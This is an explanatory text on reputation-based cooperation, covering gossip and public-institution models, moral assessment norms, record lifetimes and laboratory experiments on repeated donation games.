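Theorists often justify assuming that reputations are public by saying that people gossip. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, calculate how much gossip the assumption requires. In their model, everyone first plays with everyone else, once as donor and once as recipient. Each person then privately judges every donor by one randomly chosen act. T rounds of gossip follow. In each round, everyone picks a random peer for each person being judged and adopts the peer's opinion of that person. The cycle of play, judgement and gossip repeats until reputations settle.

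The amount of gossip is τ = T/N, where T is the number of rounds of gossip and N is the population size. Dividing by N makes sense because copying produces agreement more slowly in larger populations. If Anna and Clara each copy somebody's opinion of Ben, they are certain to agree only if they pick the same person, and the chance of that is 1/N. After T rounds, a fraction e^(−τ) of the initial disagreement remains. In a group of 100, a τ of 0.11 means 11 rounds, which remove only about a tenth of the disagreement.

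That tenth is enough for stern judging at b/c = 5. The table gives the minimum for both norms, assuming 2 per cent assessment errors and no other errors. The figures for simple standing come from combining Murase and Hilbe's conditions with the gossip model.

| b/c | Stern judging: hG needed | τ needed | Rate of help at that point | Simple standing: hG needed | τ needed | Rate of help at that point |
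|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 67% | 0.978 | 0.61 | 96% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 60% | 0.989 | 1.03 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 56% | 0.995 | 1.54 | 98% |

Stern judging needs much less gossip to be stable than to produce high cooperation. At the minimum τ for stability when b/c = 5, people still refuse to help 44 per cent of the time, and raising the rate of help to 90 per cent takes a τ of about 0.77. When there is too little gossip, refusers invade stern judging, whereas simple standing is invaded by unconditional helpers, who do no immediate harm.

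Kawakatsu and colleagues derived the critical τ for stern judging against unconditional helpers and refusers. Murase and Hilbe obtained the same value against every other action rule, including those that help at random. Some gossip is necessary at any finite b/c, and no amount is enough if b/c is below the threshold for public assessment.

#### Large groups and inaccurate retelling

Because τ is the number of rounds divided by N, larger groups need proportionally more gossip. At b/c = 5, each person must ask about every other person 11 times between judgements in a group of 100 and 113 times in a group of 1,000. Murase and Hilbe suggest that the difficulty of aligning opinions may limit the size of groups that can cooperate through reputation.

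Gossip can also introduce errors. In Kawakatsu and colleagues' model, listeners sometimes come away with the opposite of the opinion they asked for. When errors in both directions are equally common, more gossip is necessary, and the minimum b/c rises even if gossip never stops. The effect depends on the error rate per conversation multiplied by the group size, N, so a group of 1,000 would need one-tenth the error rate of a group of 100 to do equally well.

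If listeners tend to turn bad reports into good ones, stern judging needs less gossip to stabilize cooperation. If they tend to turn good reports into bad ones, it needs more when distortion is rare, but a strong bias of this kind reduces the amount needed when distortion is common. Strongly biased gossip can then stabilize cooperation in fewer rounds than perfectly accurate gossip, because people soon agree when nearly all distortions point the same way. Under stern judging, people who agree that somebody is bad can approve of one another's refusals to help that person.

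This doesn't show that lying is harmless, because the model assumes that everyone distorts everybody's reputation at the same rates. A self-interested liar would praise friends and speak badly of rivals. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* lists dishonest gossip among the field's unsolved problems. Stanford University (2024) describes another model in which cooperation thrived only when gossip was accurate.

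Listeners might protect themselves from false gossip by comparing several reports. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* considers such cross-checking, along with social bonds between gossipers, as a possible source of honesty. If three independent reports are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong only about 3 per cent of the time. Reports that trace back to one speaker offer no such protection, and they become more common as people copy one another, so the copying that produces agreement also makes cross-checking less useful.

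#### Who pays for it

The model of Kawakatsu and colleagues assumes that gossip is free and that nobody can opt out, but even a small cost would matter. With b = 5, c = 1 and just enough gossip for stern judging, a person gains about 2.2 on average from one turn as donor and one as recipient with the same partner. In a group of 100, the person also asks about that partner 11 times. If asking cost more than about 0.2 each time, the total cost of gossip would exceed the gains from cooperation. In a group of 1,000, the limit would be about 0.02.

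Listening to gossip benefits the listener. Murase and Hilbe show that a donor earns more the better her opinions match those of her observers, because she then makes fewer refusals that they consider unjustified. The speaker's gain is less obvious. In *Explaining the evolution of gossip*, Pan, Hsiao and colleagues (2024) propose that people behave better toward known gossipers because they care what the gossipers will tell others. Gossipers receive this extra help, so gossiping can spread even though everyone else also benefits from the information.

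### Public institutions and other shared sources

Agreement is easier to reach if people consult the same source. Kawakatsu and colleagues also analyse a version in which one randomly chosen person serves as the source in each period. For every opinion, people adopt the source's view with probability Q and otherwise keep their own. Two people are certain to agree if both consulted the source, which happens with probability Q². Consulting the source has the same effect as gossip among peers with τ = −ln(1 − Q²).

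Under stern judging with a 2 per cent error rate, people must take about 33 per cent of their opinions from the source when b/c is 5, 42 per cent when it is 3 and 52 per cent when it is 2. These shares don't depend on the size of the population, which is the main advantage of a public record over word of mouth. The source is an ordinary member of the population who makes as many mistakes as anyone else, but people who share a mistake still approve of each other's refusals.

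The same mathematics applies to the empathetic observers of the previous section, who judge a donor by the donor's opinion of the recipient. Taking the donor's view with probability Q² is equivalent to consulting the source with probability Q, so at b/c = 5, empathy in about 11 per cent of judgements would be enough.

Choosing the source at random leaves out the danger that whoever runs a permanent institution can sell or withhold good reputations. Two other problems arise even if the institution is honest.

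A population may have several institutions. In *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022), people share opinions within their own group but not across groups, so the model approaches private assessment as the number of groups grows. Even two groups seriously reduce cooperation. Suppose that the groups are equal in size, everyone is a stern judge and 2 per cent of assessments are wrong. When a group judges one of its own members, the donor and the judges have the same opinion of the recipient, so 98 per cent of members have a good reputation within their group. When it judges an outsider, the outsider has acted on the other group's opinion, and the two groups agree about a recipient only half the time. People therefore help 98 per cent of recipients from their own group and 50 per cent of the others, even though group membership is not part of the norm. By the same calculation,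 stern judges can resist players who always refuse to help if there are at most eight equal groups at b/c = 5, or four at b/c = 3.

The other problem is how an institution combines opinions. Mun, Le and Baek (2024), in *Making public reputation out of private assessments*, use graded reputations between 0 and 1 and have everyone adopt the average of all private opinions. Everyone then agrees completely, but only four of the leading eight norms keep cooperation stable against errors. These are the four that approve when a good person helps a bad one, which excludes stern judging.

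To see why, suppose that everyone's reputation has slipped from 1 to 0.9, and that donors give 90 per cent of full help to match. Under the graded form of stern judging, giving 0.9 to a recipient whose reputation is 0.9 earns a score of only 0.82. Donors then give 0.82, which earns 0.70, and the next two scores are 0.58 and 0.51. Reputations end up at one half even though nobody disagrees. Under simple standing, the same slip to 0.9 leads to 0.91, then 0.92, and eventually back to 1. Stern judging avoids this decline in ordinary models of public assessment because observers there give a verdict of either good or bad, which stops small doubts from accumulating, as they would if an institution published average ratings.

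Averaging also hides differences in how people judge. Someone who adopts a slightly different assessment rule still treats others much as everyone else does, because their opinions are averaged with everyone else's. Mun and colleagues find that such newcomers do as well as the residents and can spread by random drift.

### Looking more than once

People can also agree without communicating if each gathers enough evidence. In *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024) study observers who look at several of a person's acts before forming an opinion. They summarize the successful approach as "look twice, forgive once". Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, connects the work to social media, which give people a great deal of information about how others behave.

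A simple calculation for a population of discriminators shows why both halves of the slogan matter. These discriminators use image scoring, judge privately and misjudge 2 per cent of the acts they see.

| How observers form an opinion | Share of opinions that are favourable |
|---|---|
| They look at one act | 50% |
| They look at two acts and require both to be good | 0.04% |
| They look at two acts and require at least one to be good | 99.96% |

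If observers look at only one act, a mistaken bad opinion leads to a refusal, which leads to another bad opinion, and so on until half of all opinions are bad. Looking at two acts without forgiving is worse, because either act can ruin a reputation. If observers forgive a single apparent refusal, a bad opinion requires two, which is rare when most people help. A player who always refuses still looks bad to 96 per cent of observers.

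Forgiveness also fixes an old flaw in image scoring, which is that discriminators damage their own reputations by refusing to help bad recipients. Because observers excuse a single refusal, a discriminator who refuses one bad recipient usually keeps her good reputation. Unconditional helpers no longer have an advantage over her, and players who always refuse do far worse than either.

But a player who sometimes refuses at random can exploit the rule. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player who helps at random 84 per cent of the time still has a good reputation with 97 per cent of observers, and earns 2.07 over one turn in each role, compared with 2.00 for the discriminators. A contest among only discriminators, unconditional helpers and unconditional refusers would not reveal this weakness. Murase and Hilbe's reasoning would also lead us to expect the weakness. In this simple version, nearly everyone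 agrees because nearly everyone is good, and opinions remain independent, so a donor gains nothing by paying attention to whom she refuses.

### Judging people by how others treat them

When Anna helps Ben, anyone watching learns that she probably thinks well of him. In *Indirect reciprocity with dual private assessment* (2026), which Kobe University describes in a news release, Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues let observers use this clue to update their opinion of the recipient at the same time as they update their opinion of the donor as usual. A particularly effective rule was recipient image scoring, under which observers judge anyone who receives help as good and anyone who does not as bad.

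Tham and colleagues used the supercomputer Fugaku to search more than a million combinations of norms. They found 61 that were highly cooperative and evolutionarily stable, and all 61 judged the recipient in some way.

The rule works somewhat like consulting a single source, because everyone who sees the donor's act learns her opinion of the recipient without having to spend time talking. But it depends on several people watching the same act. Murase and Hilbe's proof extends to norms that judge recipients, so such norms can't stabilize cooperation if opinions remain independent.

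The three stern judges of the previous section, whose quarrel began when Clara misjudged Ben and refused to help him, show both the benefit and the danger of recipient image scoring. If Anna had also used it, Clara's refusal would have convinced her that Ben was bad. Anna and Clara would then have agreed about Ben, and neither would have condemned the other for refusing to help him. But Ben, who did nothing wrong, would have lost his good reputation with Anna as well as Clara. Each new refusal would have confirmed that he was bad, until he got a chance to restore his reputation by helping someone.

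Donors who don't follow the norm can also damage recipients' reputations. A player who refuses everyone gives a bad reputation to each person they meet, because observers cannot tell such a refusal from a deserved one. Tham warns that judging people by how others treat them could contribute to exclusion and bullying, if people treat someone badly simply because they see others do so. She adds that researchers have not yet established whether people actually form reputations this way.

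## Models of what a record contains and how long it lasts

In most of the models so far, each observed act replaces a player's old reputation. A reputation system can also keep old information. Observers can hold a donor's past against them, count every refusal, or delete marks after a set time. When records last longer, a player who refuses loses more, but errors also do damage for longer.

### Reputations that recover slowly

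Under a third-order norm, observers consider the donor's previous reputation as well as the act. The formula that Glynatsi and colleagues derived for the value of a good reputation shows why this strengthens the incentive to help. Suppose a good player receives b more than a bad one before their next turn as donor. Let p be the amount by which the good player is more likely to come out of that turn with a good reputation. A fraction p of the advantage then survives the first turn, p² survives the second, and so on, which adds up to

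v = b + pb + p²b + … = b/(1 − p).

(The full formula also subtracts any extra help good players give.) Second-order norms ignore the donor's past, so p = 0 and v = b. As reputations change more slowly, p gets closer to 1 and a good reputation is worth more.

Under staying, the seventh of the leading eight, a donor's reputation does not change when the recipient is bad, whatever the donor does. So p is the share of bad players, multiplied by 1 − 2μ to allow for assessment errors. If all three error rates are 10 per cent, 19 per cent of players are bad and p is about 0.15. A good reputation is then worth 1.18b, so staying needs a b/c of only 1.31, compared with 1.54 for stern judging. If b/c is 3, all three error rates can reach about 25 per cent under staying and 22 per cent under stern judging.

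The advantage depends on errors being common. With error rates of 2 per cent, few recipients are bad, and a good reputation is worth only 4 per cent more than b.

Judging, the eighth norm, comes close to staying, with a required ratio of about 1.32 at 10 per cent errors. It also keeps bad donors bad after they meet bad recipients. But a good donor who rightly refuses a bad recipient loses her reputation if observers mistake the refusal for help, so good reputations last less well than under staying. Under standing, considering the donor's past doesn't raise the value of a good reputation, because bad players still get some help from bad donors.

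### A false mark that lasts one round, ten or forever

To compare how much a longer mark deters unjustified refusals with how much help it prevents, suppose that b = 3, c = 1, and each player is a recipient once and a donor once per round. Players stay for 100 rounds on average. Donors are always marked for an unjustified refusal, and are marked by mistake on 2 per cent of their other turns. They refuse to help marked players, and are not marked for this except by mistake. If a marked player is marked again, the mark's full duration starts over.

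| A mark lasts | Expected loss from one unjustified refusal | Players wrongly marked at any time | Encounters in which the donor helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 2.9 | 2% | 98% |
| 10 rounds | 25.5 | 17% | 83% |
| Forever | 21.9 | 66% | 11% |

Refusing to help saves the donor 1, so the one-round mark is already enough to deter it. Extending the mark to ten rounds multiplies the penalty by almost nine, but the extra deterrence is unnecessary here, and donors withhold help from 17 per cent of players who did nothing wrong.

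The permanent mark is worse in both respects. Players with a permanent mark lose nothing more by refusing, so they stop helping, whereas a player with a ten-round mark still loses about 2.2 by refusing again. Unmarked players then get help only from the third of the population that is also unmarked, and they can expect to get a false mark before long. Both effects lower the value of a clean record, so the permanent mark deters less than the ten-round one.

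Longer marks are useful when many refusals go unrecorded. If only a tenth of refusals led to a mark, and false marks were as common as before, a player would lose about 0.2 by refusing under the one-round rule, which is too little to deter anyone. Under the ten-round rule, an unmarked player would lose about 2 by refusing. Marks can be short when nearly all refusals are recorded.

### Whether more complex norms do better

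Staying does well in a calculation of stability, which doesn't show how norms fare when players keep trying new strategies. Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018), in *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, simulated this and let observers consider the recipient's previous reputation in addition to the information that third-order norms use. This gives 65,536 possible norms and lets players choose among 256 action rules. Each simulation had 50 players who all held the same opinion of each person, with b/c = 5 and error rates of 1 per cent.

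Santos and colleagues measured a norm's complexity by the number of terms in the shortest logical statement of when a donor is good. Under image scoring, the donor is good if she helped, which takes one term. Under simple standing, she is good if she helped or if the recipient was bad, which takes two. Stern judging takes four, and the most complex norms take 32.

Stern judging produced help in more than 90 per cent of encounters, and none of the more complex norms did noticeably better. This remained true when players paid a cost for complex action rules. Memory did not make good norms more common. About 2 per cent of third-order norms reached 90 per cent cooperation, compared with only 0.2 per cent of the larger set. Simple standing sustained high cooperation with third-order strategies, but not once players could use more elaborate ones.

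The successful norms shared a pattern in how they judged donors whose recipients had the same present and previous reputation. Donors become good by helping a consistently good recipient and bad by refusing one. Good donors stay good if they refuse a consistently bad recipient and become bad if they help one. Only four of the leading eight fit this pattern. The norm "staying" doesn't, because it lets good donors help bad recipients without penalty. That is probably why the two methods favour different norms. Staying makes refusers lose more, but in a small population unconditional helpers can spread by chance unless the norm punishes them too.

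These results provide little evidence about long records, because the simulations added only one earlier reputation. Santos and colleagues do, though, cite a similar finding from Chrysanthos Dellarocas's model of online trading, in which publishing a seller's detailed history produced no more cooperation than publishing only the latest rating.

### Records without context

Stern judging and the rest of the leading eight require observers to know the recipient's reputation when they judge the donor. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, ask what a very large population can achieve when a record lists only a person's own acts. In their model, players enter and leave continually, meet random partners and see only each other's records.

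With payoffs scaled so that mutual help gives each player 1 and mutual refusal gives 0, t is what a player gains by refusing a partner who helps, and s is what a player saves by refusing a partner who refuses. Under a record without context, refusing lowers the player's future payoff by the same amount in both cases. Players can therefore strictly prefer to help those who help and refuse those who refuse only if t is smaller than s.

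In the donation game, t and s are equal (both are 0.5 when b = 3 and c = 1), so always refusing is the only equilibrium in which players strictly prefer what they do. Image scoring has the same flaw, and a longer list of past acts does not remove it.

Helping is less risky in some games when the partner helps too, as when animals mob a predator together. If t is below both s and 1, cooperation can become nearly universal as lives grow long and errors rare. If t is 1 or more, the same outcome requires s to exceed t + t², which is 3.75 when t = 1.5. Clark and colleagues show that some players must then help even partners who are going to refuse. In their construction, these players are one recorded refusal away from permanent exclusion. Because they help everyone, they collect recorded refusals more slowly, and fewer players end up excluded.

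#### How noise limits severity

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky studied a simpler rule in an earlier paper, *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (2020). A player's record is good until it shows K refusals, then bad forever. Two players with good records help each other, and in all other pairs both refuse. Some acts of help are mistakenly recorded as refusals, so almost every long-lived player ends up with a bad record if K is small. But a large K lets players with clean records refuse many times before their records turn bad.

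Suppose players stay for 100 rounds on average, 2 per cent of helpful acts are recorded as refusals, t = 0.5 and s = 2.5. With K = 5, about 87 per cent of players would have good records if only these errors led to marks. But a good player who refuses a bad one also gets a mark, because the record omits the reason. Bad records therefore spread until only about 5 per cent of players have good ones. With K = 20, nearly everyone keeps a good record, but a newcomer gains 0.5 by refusing once and loses only about 0.014 in future payoff. At this level of noise, no value of K both keeps most records good and deters newcomers from refusing.

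With much longer lives and much less noise, the rule can work if t is below s/(1 + s). At most a share s/(1 + s) of players then have good records, which is 71 per cent for t = 0.5 and s = 2.5. The nearly full cooperation in the 2021 paper requires strategies that also use the timing of past acts.

Most of these limits disappear if the record also shows what the partner did in the same encounter. Clark and colleagues prove that cooperation is then possible in any prisoner's dilemma, including the donation game, when lives are long and noise is low. Observers don't need to know the partner's history, because the partner's act is enough to distinguish a refusal between two good players from one that a bad record justified.

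#### Records that people can edit

These results assume that players cannot alter their own records. In Pei's *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2025), players can erase entries, and those who live long enough almost never cooperate.

A player who can erase entries can always present the same record tomorrow as today, so their prospects never get worse. They therefore lose by refusing to help only if helping would have improved those prospects, which can improve only up to a limit. Suppose a player values each round 1 per cent less than the one before and can earn at most 3 per round. The whole future is then worth at most 300. If each act of help lowers the player's payoff by 1 and must raise the value of the future by at least that much, the player can expect to help only about 300 times, however long they live.

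Adding false entries has a similar effect if monitoring is noisy. A player's prospects can then only get worse, and errors reduce helpful players' prospects until they have too little left to lose to keep cooperating. Pei finds that some cooperation can survive at intermediate lifespans. So although a longer life usually makes reputation more valuable, it can destroy cooperation when people control their own records.

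### When marks should expire

In the models above, a bad mark is useful as a punishment. Buyers and lenders also use marks to predict quality, and *Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021) shows that this use alone can shut a market down if marks are permanent. Sellers in the model are good or bad, and their quality changes at random over time. Buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth and report its quality afterwards.

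Suppose a good product is worth 2, a bad one is worth nothing, and each costs the seller 1. If 40 per cent of sellers are good, a product from an unknown seller is worth 0.8 on average, which is less than it costs, so nobody buys it. A product from a seller with a bad mark is worth even less at first. Its expected value rises as the mark ages, because the seller may have improved, but it never exceeds 0.8. Nobody buys from that seller again, so they can never earn a better report. Every good seller turns bad sooner or later and gets such a mark, so permanent records eventually exclude everyone.

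Deleting bad marks can keep the market open. Suppose a seller's quality is redrawn once a year on average, each seller offers ten products a year, and the system records only bad marks. Unmarked sellers then include many who sold good products recently. Bad marks need to last only about 19 days for half the unmarked sellers to be good, which is enough for buyers to cover the cost. About 80 per cent of sellers can then trade at any time. If marks last a year, 83 per cent of unmarked sellers are good, but only 37 per cent of all sellers can trade, and many of those excluded have improved.

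Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo conclude that when average quality is low, bad marks must last long enough and good marks must be short-lived or absent. If good marks lasted forever, good sellers would stay marked, and the unmarked group would consist of sellers whose bad marks had expired. These sellers are at best of average quality, so nobody would buy from them.

Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo contrast this with work by Ronel Elul and Piero Gottardi, who favoured forgetting defaults and remembering successful repayments forever. In that work, records influence how much effort borrowers make. In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's main model, sellers cannot affect their quality, and the problem is that buyers avoid sellers who might have improved. The best lifetime for a mark therefore depends on whether people behave badly by choice or vary in quality, and credit registers that delete old marks have to judge which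 is the case.

### Personal experience or reputation

People who meet repeatedly can also rely on their own memory of each other. In *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues compare the two sources of information in one model. Players using direct reciprocity follow generous tit-for-tat, which considers only what a partner did to them. Players using indirect reciprocity follow generous scoring, which considers the partner's latest act toward anyone, but they misread acts toward others with probability ε. Both kinds of player always respond to help with help and sometimes forgive a refusal.

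Let δ be the chance that two players who have just met will meet again, and n the population size. As before, cooperation through personal experience requires δ to be at least c/b, which is one third when b = 3 and c = 1. Cooperation through reputation requires

δ ≥ c / [b + (n − 2)((1 − 2ε)b − c)].

In a group of 50 with the same b and c, reputation needs only a 1.4 per cent chance of meeting again to sustain cooperation if people misread 10 per cent of acts, and an 8 per cent chance if they misread 30 per cent. The two requirements are equal at an error rate of one third, and above about 34 per cent reputation cannot sustain cooperation however often people meet. Weighing both sources together never makes cooperation possible where neither would sustain it alone.

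This comparison favours personal experience because it assumes people never misread what a partner does to them. If both sources are equally noisy, reputation can support cooperation wherever personal experience can.

A strategy that can sustain cooperation may still fail to spread. In simulations, direct reciprocity produced more cooperation than indirect reciprocity when players met many times, even if nobody misread anything. Players using generous scoring damage their reputations with one another when they refuse to help players who refused others, so they do well only once they are common. Players using generous tit-for-tat keep helping each other regardless of how they treat players who refuse to help. Frequent experimentation with new strategies also hurt indirect reciprocity more than direct reciprocity, because it kept any one strategy from becoming common.

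When players could choose their source of information, they learned to use reputation if meetings were moderately frequent and reports were reliable. They relied on their own experience if meetings were frequent and reports were noisy. If meetings were few and reports were noisy, they mostly refused to help.

Hübner, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas*, found that the result for generous scoring depends on the donation game, in which the effect of one player's help does not depend on what the other does. If the payoffs depart from this even slightly, and observers make errors, strategies that respond only to a partner's latest act can no longer sustain cooperation through reputation. A player who tracks how several people have acted can do better against these strategies.

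Cooperation becomes possible again if players also consider what their partner's last opponent did. Clark and colleagues add the same information to their records. Hübner and colleagues prove that strategies using this information can sustain full cooperation in every two-player social dilemma, whether players rely on experience, reputation or both, provided they meet often enough and errors are rare enough. The proof also covers private opinions, which undermine most of the leading eight. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the strategies they construct give every deviant the same payoff as everyone else, so these strategies are no more evolutionarily stable than generous tit-for-tat or generous scoring.

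## Laboratory experiments with people

In the models, a norm lasts because its rivals earn less and die out. In a laboratory, participants who do badly stay until the session ends, and nobody introduces rare newcomers with a different norm to see whether they would do better. These experiments therefore test which norms people bring with them and what they learn in an hour or two, rather than which norms are evolutionarily stable. They can also show whether people notice and use the information that stable norms depend on.

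### Partners who make mistakes

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied errors in repeated play between two partners. Their 384 participants at Harvard played the simultaneous donation game with about ten partners in turn, never the same one twice. After each round a pair continued with probability 7/8, so pairings lasted eight rounds on average. In most sessions the computer reversed one intended act in eight, which made about two errors in an average pairing. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own act, but they saw only what their partner did, not what the partner had meant to do.

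The table covers the last four pairings of each session, when players had some practice. "Lenient" players kept helping straight after a partner's first refusal. "Forgiving" players had stopped helping an uncooperative partner and then started again.

| b/c | Acts reversed | Help in all rounds | Lenient | Forgiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 in 8 | 32% | 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1 in 8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
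| 2.5 | 1 in 8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | none | 78% | 42% | 19% |

(The text of the paper gives 17 per cent, not 29, for leniency in the first row.)

Help was rarest at a ratio of 1.5, where always refusing is the only equilibrium. To see why tit-for-tat fails there, suppose Anna refuses once and Ben answers with one refusal. The pair may not play again, and the computer may reverse Ben's act, so Anna loses only 0.66b on average. With b = 1.5c, that is 0.98c, slightly less than the c she saved by refusing.

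Errors made people more patient. Players let a first refusal pass in 42 per cent of cases when the computer reversed no acts, and in 77 per cent when it reversed one act in sixteen. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the first refusal was an error. Their patience seems to have prevented most of the harm from errors, since the overall rates of help in these two conditions, 78 and 82 per cent, did not differ significantly. When the computer reversed one act in eight, help fell to 59 per cent.

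Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which of 20 strategies best explained the choices. They found no sign of win-stay lose-shift, even at a ratio of 4, where it is an equilibrium and where the simulations of Imhof and colleagues favour it. They had suspected that people would find it odd to start helping again just because both players had refused. At that ratio with the higher error rate, tit-for-tat accounted for only 7 per cent of players and the more patient tit-for-two-tats for 20 per cent. With the lower error rate, tit-for-two-tats and a version that waits for three refusals accounted for about two thirds of players between them.

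As in the game without errors, tit-for-two-tats is not stable at any of the four ratios, because players who alternate between refusing and helping can exploit it. Yet no measurable share of participants alternated. At a ratio of 4 with the higher error rate, 23 per cent always refused, although this strategy did poorly against so many conditional helpers. Selection would have favoured any alternators and reduced the number of refusers, but neither happened in a 90-minute session.

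The pairings were too short to distinguish players who punish for many rounds from players who punish forever. Participants also knew the exact error rate, which people outside a laboratory rarely do. However, FORRT's atlas entry on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* lists one replication of the main result, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and counts it as successful.

### What each partner can see

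The information people receive can also contain errors. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) varied only the information players received about each other's acts. Under perfect monitoring, each player saw the partner's true act. Under public monitoring, each act produced a signal that was wrong 10 per cent of the time, and both players saw both signals. Under private monitoring, each player saw only the signal about the partner's act, so neither knew what the other had seen.

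Cooperation should be hardest to sustain under private monitoring. If Anna is sure that Ben helps, she should treat a signal of refusal as a mistake and go on helping. But if she always does that, Ben can refuse without consequence. In theory, cooperation survives only if players randomize their choices with finely balanced probabilities, which few participants would work out during an experiment.

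The participants cooperated anyway. The figures below come from the 2015 working paper by Aoyagi and colleagues, which reports on 206 people at New York University. The benefit-to-cost ratio was 3.8, and after each round a pair had a 0.9 probability of playing another. The first two rows show the rates of help in the last four games of each session.

| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
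| Help in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Help in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Help after helping and seeing a refusal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Help after refusing and seeing help | 22% | 47% | 35% |
| Players with lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |

People who saw every act correctly helped less than people who shared noisy signals (46 against 58 per cent, a statistically significant difference). But in an earlier experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette, help declined as public signals became noisier, so the higher figure is weak evidence that noise is good for cooperation. Across experiments, people retaliate less readily when they know the signals are unreliable, which offsets some of the harm that noise does.

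Whether people shared the same record of past behavior mattered less than the theory would suggest. Significantly fewer people helped under private monitoring than under public monitoring in the first round, but the difference over all rounds was not significant. *Private Monitoring Revisited*, which compared several sets of payoffs, found that public signals produced more cooperation than private ones only when the benefit-to-cost ratio was low. A ratio of 3.8 may have been high enough for people to cooperate without a shared history.

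Aoyagi and colleagues also measured how strongly players reacted to a signal, by subtracting their rate of help after a bad signal from their rate after a good one. One equilibrium, a relative of generous tit-for-tat, requires this difference to be exactly

c / [δ(1 − 2ε)b],

where δ is the chance of another round and ε here is the chance that a signal is wrong in either direction. With these payoffs the required difference is 0.29 under perfect monitoring and 0.37 when a tenth of signals are wrong. A noisy signal exposes a refusal less reliably, so players have to react to it more strongly to make refusing equally unattractive. The participants did the opposite. Their average reaction was 0.35 under perfect monitoring, 0.25 under public monitoring and 0.30 under private monitoring.

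In *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2016) found that a significant share of participants used strategies like generous tit-for-tat, but those with inaccurate signals did not tend to retaliate more than those with accurate ones.

When people discount bad signals because they are unreliable, refusing becomes more attractive. Participants in the experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues may have avoided this problem by reacting to bad signals for longer. A measure based on the latest signal does not capture punishment that builds up over several rounds, and about a fifth of players under private monitoring seem to have kept a running tally of good and bad signals. Under perfect monitoring, the strategies that best fitted play, apart from always refusing, were tit-for-tat and grim, which both react to a single refusal.

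The private condition was only partly private, because participants saw the complete history of acts and signals after each game and could learn how often their suspicions had been wrong. People outside the laboratory rarely get such a record after a misunderstanding. The experiment also had no third parties, so it cannot show whether observers who disagree about one person come to disagree about everyone else, which is how private assessment destroys cooperation in the models of reputation.

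### Strangers with a record

Partners who meet repeatedly can rely on their own memories of each other. In a 2009 experiment described by Aoyagi and colleagues, John Duffy and Jack Ochs compared fixed pairs with groups of 6 and 14, where this was not possible because everyone got a new partner each round and saw only what their own partners did. Cooperation was still theoretically possible in these groups, because one refusal to cooperate could set off a chain of refusals that eventually reached the original offender, but the groups could not sustain it. Later experiments of this kind found cooperation only in very small groups.

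Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, ran the first laboratory test of indirect reciprocity, giving players a record of how others had behaved. The game lasted only six rounds. Players who had given to others received more, though not from the people they had helped.

This supports the basic claim that a good record attracts help, but it does not show how people judge a refusal, because image scoring and standing both predict that generous people will receive more. To tell the two norms apart, an experimenter needs donors who have refused to help someone with a bad reputation, and observers who know that they did.

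In the experiment reported in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (Milinski, Semmann and colleagues, 2001), each group included a player with secret instructions always to refuse help, as Milinski's 2016 review, *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, explains. The other players therefore met someone who plainly did not deserve help. In one condition, players saw only what a person had done. In the other, they also saw the past behaviour of the people that person had helped or refused. If players judged by standing, this extra information should have protected the reputation of anyone who had refused the secret refuser, but it made no detectable difference. Milinski and colleagues suggested that judging by standing may require too much memory and attention.

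A null result like this shows how people act when given a lot of information in the middle of a game, but not whether they would excuse a justified refusal if the context were easier to understand.

### Do people excuse a justified refusal?

Much of the later work suggests that people do consider the context of a recipient's past acts, at least in part. According to Tateishi and Imada's review of earlier experiments, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005) gave donors either no information, the recipient's last act, or that act together with its context. Donors helped most often when they had the context. Donors who had refused to help a bad recipient were also more likely to receive help than those who had refused a good one. However, Ule and colleagues (2009) let donors pay a small amount to see the context, and found that conditional helpers who looked only at the recipient's own acts were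 about twice as common as those who also used the context.

The experiment in *Reputation-based cooperation* (Swakman, Molleman and colleagues, 2016) is the most informative on this question because it recorded who looked at the context of a recipient's past decisions as well as what they did next. The 160 participants, in Amsterdam and Groningen, played 100 rounds in groups of ten. In each round, a donor could pay 200 points to give an anonymous recipient 250, a benefit-to-cost ratio of only 1.25. The donor saw three of the recipient's recent decisions. In twelve of the sixteen groups, the donor could also click on one of these decisions to see the information the recipient had when making it. This was free in six groups and cost 5 points in the other six.

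Donors asked for context in roughly a third of the decisions where they could. They asked mostly about refusals, which accounted for 62.5 per cent of requests when context was free and 87.5 per cent when it cost 5 points. Requests were most frequent when the record was mixed, apparently because donors found a record of three gifts or three refusals clear enough without context.

Donors often helped a recipient when they learned that the recipient had refused to help an unhelpful person, but did so much less often when the person refused had been helpful. Learning whom a recipient had helped made less difference, though donors somewhat favoured those who had helped cooperative people.

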